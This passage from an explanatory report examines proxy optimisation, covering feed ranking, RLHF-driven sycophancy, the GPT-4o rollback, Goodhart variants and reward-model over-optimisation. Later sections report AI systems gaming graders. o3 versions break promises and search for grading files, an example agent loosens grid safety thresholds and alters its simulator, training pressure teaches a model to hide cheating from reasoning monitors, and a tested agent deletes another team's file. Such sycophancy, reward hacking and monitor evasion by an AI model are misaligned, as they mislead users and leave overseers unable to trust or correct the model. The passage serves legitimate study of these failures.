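Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American adults who used the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each participant, and covered the page so that the participant couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They then showed each participant both sets, mixed in random order. For every tweet, they asked about the author's emotions, the reader's own emotions, any hostility towards the other political side, and whether the reader wanted to be shown tweets like it.

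The chronological tweets are a useful baseline because they come from accounts that users chose to follow. If the algorithm's selection was angrier, that choice couldn't explain the difference. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

In a preprint of the same study, Milli and colleagues (2023) report the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings varied in the chronological timeline. By convention, social scientists regard an effect of 0.2 as small and one of 0.5 as medium.

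| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
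| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The prediction was the only one of the five main hypotheses that failed.

The last two rows bear most directly on the argument for engagement. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological timeline. But by the users' own account, the algorithm chose only slightly better tweets overall and clearly worse political ones. Engagement was therefore some guide to what people wanted, but a surprisingly weak one for an algorithm built to personalise, and it was misleading on politics.

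Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person. The resulting tweets were happier than those the algorithm chose and contained less anger, partisanship and hostility.

But the timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers didn't feel measurably better about their opponents than they did after reading the algorithm's timeline. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing readers more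 tweets from their own side.

The experiment has limits as a test of stated preferences. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of the tweets available for re-ranking, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The experiment also covered only a single moment, whereas ranking can change what people write and whom they follow over months. Some participants probably disowned angry political tweets because wanting them sounds bad, as a defender of revealed preferences could argue. But participants trying to look good might also have asked for more tweets from the other side, and they didn't.

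Other studies agree that stated preferences and engagement produce different feeds, but not about partisan bubbles. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds. These feeds were less like an engagement-maximising feed than randomly generated feeds were. The participants also kept a similar amount of news from across the political divide. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people re-rank their feeds by values they had selected, and found no correlation between the new order and the engagement order.

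### Some choices reveal more than others

If behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people value, a designer might look for the most reliable kinds of behaviour. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offer some evidence. They recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and asked about their values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal achievement. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts on their feeds. The researchers correlated each person's ranking of the values with several other rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

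Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with their stated values, so the algorithm favoured the posts that suited people less.

Their engagement suggests a reason:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
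| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People seem to repost and like what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but according to documentation Twitter published in 2023, its formula could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Under X's more recent weights, a reply still counts for ten likes. An algorithm with such weights could learn to show a user more of the kind of post they keep arguing with.

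Epstein and colleagues propose this feedback loop as an explanation, but say that nobody has tested it causally. The engagement figures also come from only 961 actions by 149 people. A replication confirmed the misalignment for Democrats but found a slight positive correlation for Republicans. Still, the result suggests that a platform could substantially improve its proxy without surveys, by giving less weight to replies and more to follows and reposts.

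### Learning an objective from ratings

Developers of AI assistants face a harder version of the problem because an assistant can write almost anything, whereas a feed picks from existing posts. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to judge answers and train a model to imitate the judgements. This model, called a reward model, serves as the assistant's objective function.

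People find it hard to give consistent marks out of ten, so raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

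Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model starts with arbitrary scores, and training adjusts its parameters to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of raters prefer A, the scores should end up about 0.41 apart, because the formula gives 60% at that gap. Adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between scores.

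The developers then train the assistant by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the assistant from changing too much, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as:

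maximise average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance here is a standard measure of how far the answers' probabilities have shifted. The number β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. In the ideal case, the best solution makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward.

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose the starting model corrects a user's factual mistake 80% of the time and agrees with it 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees. The reward model learns to score agreement 0.41 higher than correction. When β, the weight on the reward, is 1, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5, and the assistant agrees 27% of the time. It agrees 65% of the time when β is 5 and 94% when β is 10.

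Training has turned a mild preference among raters into a nearly fixed habit of the assistant. The reward model learned the raters' preference correctly, but the raters didn't choose what the developers hoped they would. Reinforcement learning can also exploit a reward model's errors, but this example involves none. If 60% of raters had preferred the correction instead, training with β at 5 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

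Shapira and colleagues prove that, under gentle optimisation, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user's mistake have a higher average reward than answers that correct it, and falls if they have a lower one. To test public reward models, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Optimising for these rewards therefore makes an assistant more sycophantic on a large minority of questions, and users can't easily tell which.

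The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising: subtract a fixed amount of reward from answers that endorse a false claim. In the example above, the amount would be 0.41, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. But applying the correction requires a program that can detect agreement with falsehoods during training. That program is also a proxy, and the assistant may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

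Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people tend to favour answers that share their misconceptions. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat window.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that it flattered them absurdly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

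The earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that the company had tried to improve the model's default personality but "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not allow for how people's relationship with ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how user ratings may have contributed to sycophancy in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, "which had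 been holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a term to a weighted sum can reduce the influence of the others. The company had tested several changes separately, including one to the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem together.

The update then passed nearly every test:

- Automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy.
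- In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report from four employees that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.
- Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. Sycophancy didn't come up as an explicit concern in this testing, by the company's account, though three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel about it.

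OpenAI launched the update because its numbers were good, despite a few experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test couldn't independently check the thumbs signal, because both measured whether users liked the responses. An update that had learned to please users was bound to do well on the test.

The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before launches and to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

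The restored version had the same problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the restored March version. OpenAI kept that version partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. When the company replaced GPT-4o in August with GPT-5, a less validating model, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

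The two-selves model may partly explain the episode, with users enjoying flattery one answer at a time and objecting once they noticed the pattern. But the people who complained were the most vocal users, not the same group as the people in the A/B test. Nobody has published data showing that the same users first rewarded the flattery and later regretted it.

### Is user approval really to blame?

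After the GPT-4o episode, training on human approval became the standard explanation for sycophancy. Research from 2026 complicates it.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of small open models, using three tests. A model first learns to predict ordinary text, then imitates example answers, and finally trains on people's preferences between answers. If approval were the main cause of sycophancy, it should jump at the preference stage. It rose there in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After training on example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training.

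The table shows OLMo 3, the only family in which preference training raised all three scores, so the one that best fits the usual explanation:

| Test (% sycophantic) | Text prediction only | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user argues | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
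| Affirms the user when giving personal advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Even here, the example answers account for most of the rise in affirming advice. The largest jump in agreement with opinions came in the stage after preference training, which involved no human approval and had the model practise tasks whose answers a program can check.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers have failed to distinguish deferring to a claim in the prompt from giving way to a user's objection. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt contained somebody's claim about the answer, even models trained only to predict text deferred to it, and deferred more to a professor than to someone unreliable. Such deference presumably comes from human writing, where professors are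 more often right. But when the user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason or an alternative, models trained only to predict text mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave way more often.

This may not conflict with the 78.4% in the table, because the tests differ. Yang and colleagues' simulated users offered justifications and citations as well as objections, so a text predictor had claims to defer to. Yao and colleagues' result leaves some role for later training. But later training also includes imitating example answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of approval.

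People only mildly prefer answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of people's choices between pairs of answers. In one from the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable because the user was right.

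The collections differed most on how to answer users who made mistaken claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. What a reward model learns about flattery therefore depends heavily on whom the developers ask and how they put the question.

None of this rules out the thumbs signal as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The open models are much smaller and were trained on different data, and strong optimisation can amplify even a mild bias, as in the example with 60% of raters. But how much the signal contributed remains uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolates its effect.

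Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from written rules or AI judges could avoid raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI judge can also encourage flattery. They trained a small model using a judge whose marking criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, which they had picked as likely to reward flattery. These criteria rewarded supportive answers whether or not the user was right. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played down the same values.

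## How optimising an imperfect measure distorts the result

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described how past relationships between interest rates and the amount of money in the British economy broke down once the authorities used them to set policy. He concluded that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to control the outcome, a line quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

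David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) separates four mechanisms by which measures fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

### Regressional: selecting for luck

*Embedded Agency* gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. The coach will get a tall team but not the best one, because height is only loosely related to ability. The tallest candidate is probably less exceptional in ability than in height.

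We can calculate the size of this effect in a simple case. A video service has 1,000 films and scores each one as its true value plus a measurement error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

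How good is the film with that score? For bell curves, the answer is:

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Here the fraction is one half, so the top-scoring film is worth about 2.3, while the best film in the catalogue is worth about 3.2. The table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger catalogues.

| Films | Top score | Value of the top-scoring film | Value of the best film |
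|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Searching more films always leads to a better choice, even though the score increasingly exaggerates that choice's value. Designers can therefore keep optimising despite this kind of error, but they have reason to distrust the winner's score. A product team that tests many versions and launches the one with the largest measured gain should expect a smaller gain after launch, even if it ran every test perfectly.

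### A good correlation with a bad winner

In the catalogue of 1,000 films, scores and values have a correlation of 0.71. If a logging fault adds 20 points to the score of one film chosen at random, the correlation falls only to about 0.65, and an analyst looking at the whole catalogue would still call the score a fairly good guide. But that film now ranks first by a wide margin, and its expected value is 0, the same as that of a film picked at random.

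Since the optimiser uses only the film at the top, what matters is how often very large errors occur compared with very large values.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a more general result, that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Under a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that a high score still indicates value, but with a long tail, high scores can come mostly from errors. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. The random logging fault is an example of the weak law. The strong law would apply if the film kept crashing and the service logged a new viewing each time it restarted, because the top-scoring film would then be worse than a random one.

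The catalogue calculation and the logging fault example both assume that errors are independent of value, which is often false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment without that assumption.

### Extremal: leaving the range of past data

Past data describe only the options people have already tried. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model, which may learn that longer answers are always better if they were better throughout its training data. The rule is right for answers of up to a page, say, but an optimiser can produce ten pages. Gao and colleagues report seeing this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

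Collecting more data from the same range wouldn't help, because the rule is accurate there. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful. With extremal failure, more optimisation can also make the result worse, which can't happen in the catalogue with bell-curve errors.

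### Causal: pushing on a symptom

Suppose people who open a language-learning app every day learn more than people who open it once a week, because they are more motivated. The company starts sending reminders to increase daily visits. Users open the app, tap once to keep their streak and close it, so visits go up but learning stays the same.

The proxy here could have failed even if it had been accurate in past data, without noise or extreme cases. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) calls this a non-causal relationship, in which changing the proxy may not affect the goal. An experiment can detect it only if the company measures learning as well as visits, because an A/B test of visits alone would make the reminders look successful.

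### Adversarial: other people's goals

If a feed gives extra weight to comments, a cook who posts videos can leave out the recipe and promise to send it to anyone who comments. Comments then rise even though viewers are no more interested than before. The number of comments may have been a reliable sign of interest until creators learned that it affected ranking. Switching to another signal helps until creators learn about that one too.

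A model in training can manipulate its own score without a human adversary if it is capable enough to find out how the scoring works. In 2022, Gao and colleagues didn't expect this in their experiments because their models were too weak, and they warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

### Goals left out of the objective

Even a perfect measure can do damage if it covers only some of what people want. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analyse this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They make these assumptions:

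- People care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so once the resources are fully used, more of one means less of another.
- The proxy rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- The optimiser keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can.

They prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. While an omitted attribute is above that level, the optimiser can raise the proxy by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources for an attribute the proxy includes, so the process has not yet settled.

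They also give a condition under which people's overall utility falls without limit. Roughly, the condition is that gains in the attributes the objective counts cannot make up for ever larger losses in the others. For example, a user might divide ten free hours a week between a feed and friends, and value the week at the natural logarithm of the feed hours plus the natural logarithm of the hours with friends. Each extra hour of either is then worth less than the one before. The feed's objective counts only feed hours.

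| Hours on the feed | Hours with friends | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |

The feed can contribute at most 2.3, however well the optimiser does, while the loss from having no friends has no limit. The result is milder if people can manage without the omitted good. With square roots in place of logarithms, the value is 4.5 with an even split and falls no lower than 3.2, even with no friends.

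The theorem's assumption that all goals compete is the one most likely to fail in practice. When a video service fixes its buffering, viewers enjoy the evening more and also get to bed earlier. A bad product can often improve in many ways at once, and trade-offs appear only after the easy improvements run out. Designers may therefore see a proxy and the goals it omits improve together for years, and wrongly conclude that this will continue. Real optimisers also stop, or lose their users, long before they reach the theorem's limit.

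### Can a simpler proxy ever be safe?

A designer might accept an incomplete proxy as long as pursuing it never works against the true goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward, as summarised in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025).

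Making a proxy unhackable is very hard. If the system can choose any strategy, including ones that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all strategies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all strategies as equally good. Any proxy that usefully simplifies the goal will therefore be hackable.

The three feeds from the start of the report show why. Their true values were 60 for A, 48 for C and 15 for B. A proxy that scores them 60, 20 and 15 ranks them correctly. But suppose the company can also toss a coin to decide whether each user sees A or B. The coin toss averages 37.5 on both measures, so switching to it from C raises the proxy from 20 to 37.5 but lowers true value from 48 to 37.5.

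The proof generalises this example. A strategy determines how often each situation arises. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that situation and adding the results gives the strategy's expected reward. On a graph with the frequencies as axes, strategies with equal true reward therefore lie on parallel straight lines (or planes, with more dimensions), and so do strategies with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines cross, the system can move from a crossing point in a direction that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. To rule this out, the two sets must be parallel to each other and both rewards must increase in the same direction, which means they rank the strategies identically.

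The theorem depends on its assumption about strategies. If the company can launch only A, B or C, with no coin toss, the proxy above is unhackable, and Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies can exist when the number of strategies is finite. Feeds and assistants have continuous settings, so they are closer to the case in which the theorem applies. But the definition is strict. One bad swap makes a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser would ever make that swap or it would lose almost no value. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but leaves open how much value a hackable proxy would lose.

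### An extremely capable optimiser

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper by Marklund and colleagues on true and proxy rewards, examines how much a designer would have to tell a system to make it safe at the highest levels of capability. The paper compares two ignorant robots. One moves its joints at random, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and pursues an arbitrary objective. It would rearrange the world to suit that objective, which would probably be catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any result worse than some threshold between these two outcomes.

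Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain to keep an all-knowing optimiser above the threshold:

bits of information ≥ D / p

D measures how far the threshold is above what an arbitrary objective would achieve, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome. Dividing by p accounts for how long the designer's list of safe outcomes has to be. The agent will be unable to reach most of them, so the list must be long enough to include one it can reach.

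For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the level for an arbitrary objective is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. For an agent that maintains a company's software, each outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of them. How alarming the theorem is depends largely on these estimates.

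In the paper's example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. A designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but couldn't list every such trick in advance.

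The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences clearly don't work this way, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with the same value, and argue that the designer would still need an enormous amount of information. But they assume that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. If an agent could usually reach at least one outcome in a good cluster, p would be much larger and the designer would need far less information. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly how the world works and that nobody revises the objective, and neither assumption holds for today's feeds and assistants.

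### Reward models under pressure

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models from the GPT-3 series, which are tiny by today's standards. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the gold standard. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

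"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score, which stood in for human preferences, rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise.

Let d be the square root of the distance from the starting model, using the same measure of distance as the penalty in RLHF. The gold score R closely followed these curves:

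best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The first term represents what optimisation gains, and b determines how quickly the gains turn into losses. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The distance itself comes from a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

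| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. It still fitted when they then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it predicted results beyond the data used to choose it.

They interpret the two coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. Regressional error reduces the coefficient a, because some of the optimisation selects for noise. But with the kinds of noise they analyse, it can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure, in which the proxy's scores predict the gold score less well as answers become less like those in its training data.

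Larger proxies and more data produced better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making the assistant larger while keeping the same proxy did not make over-optimisation noticeably worse. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings.

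The main limitation is that the gold standard was itself a model. The experiments measured how far a proxy drifted from that model, but not how well the model's scores reflected what people want. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic could therefore score highly against such a standard.

### Models that learn to please their grader

In the 2022 experiments, models drifted towards behaviour that the proxy scored wrongly. More recent models can also work out what their grader rewards. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a way to measure reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines this as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

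Normally a grader rewards what the developers want, so a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developers. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what another authority wants. In one set, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The researchers trained one copy of a model on that set and another copy on a set with the styles swapped. If each copy then used the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might recognise the test and choose whatever would look good.

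The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified that authority correctly. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

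In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

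In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader wanted finished tasks changed little. Telling it that the grader wanted honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour. A test in which the model could falsify reports to regulators showed a similar pattern.

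These findings come from unreleased versions of an older model, so they don't show how often current products behave this way. But they suggest that good behaviour in a test can depend on what the model predicts the test will reward. Developers can't remove the problem just by adding more training tasks of the same kind, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets full marks on those too.

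On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions also opened or searched for the grading program in up to a third of attempts. In one example, a model added irrelevant code to its answer because a hidden grading file checked for it. The 2022 experiments did not show this adversarial failure.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred style. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

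### Training on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating, which makes it a proxy for what the model is doing. The proxy is useful as long as training doesn't optimise it.

Google reported in October 2026 what happened when training did. In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training:

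- Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that Google associates with cheating became 26% more common.
- The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of cheating solutions grew by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Cases the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model cheated more and hid it about four times as often.

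Google also examined a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, in which the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Many proxies work well. When a delivery company minimises route length, for example, the measure omits little that the company cares about, and the shortest routes are ordinary ones that a driver can check. Designers of a content feed or an AI assistant have to create similar conditions deliberately.

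Ordinary measurement noise is the easiest problem to handle. *Embedded Agency* suggests using Bayes' rule, which in the film example means multiplying each score by the share of its variation that comes from true value. This can change the order of the films only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, suppose values have a variance of 1, a new film has a score of 4 with an error variance of 3, and an old film has a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The new film's expected value is 1.0 and the old one's is 1.6, so the service should recommend the old one. The correction fails if the service has misjudged how large the errors can get.

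Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system whose objective omits some goals can safely raise the attributes it includes if it leaves the others at their current levels. This requires somebody to monitor the omitted attributes, even if nobody knows how to weigh them. They also find that people can do better by updating the proxy as results come in. Calculations by Gao and colleagues support this. If developers divide the same total distance into k rounds of reinforcement learning and train a new reward model on fresh judgements before each round, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. Each new reward model is trained on answers like the current ones, so extremal errors grow less. The formula assumes that a and b stay constant across rounds. Regressional error remains as large as before.

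Designers can also optimise less. Marklund and colleagues proved a result they call Goldilocks' law, which says that however little information a designer can communicate, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will do better than acting with no information. The theorem needs only a mild condition, but it doesn't identify the proxy or the right amount of pressure. Somebody has to find the stopping point by checking results against a better measure than the proxy, such as careful human review of a sample. A penalty on distance from the starting model can't fully replace those checks. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that, if the reward model's errors have a long enough tail, a model can get an extremely high reward while staying close to its starting point and being no more useful than before.

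Gaming by capable models is the hardest to rule out, but its frequency varies widely between developers. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The low rates suggest that developers can train models to game their objectives much less often. They are weaker evidence of how those models behave when they aren't being tested, because a model that recognises a test for cheating may behave better in it than it otherwise would.

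## Why designers settle on a few measurable metrics

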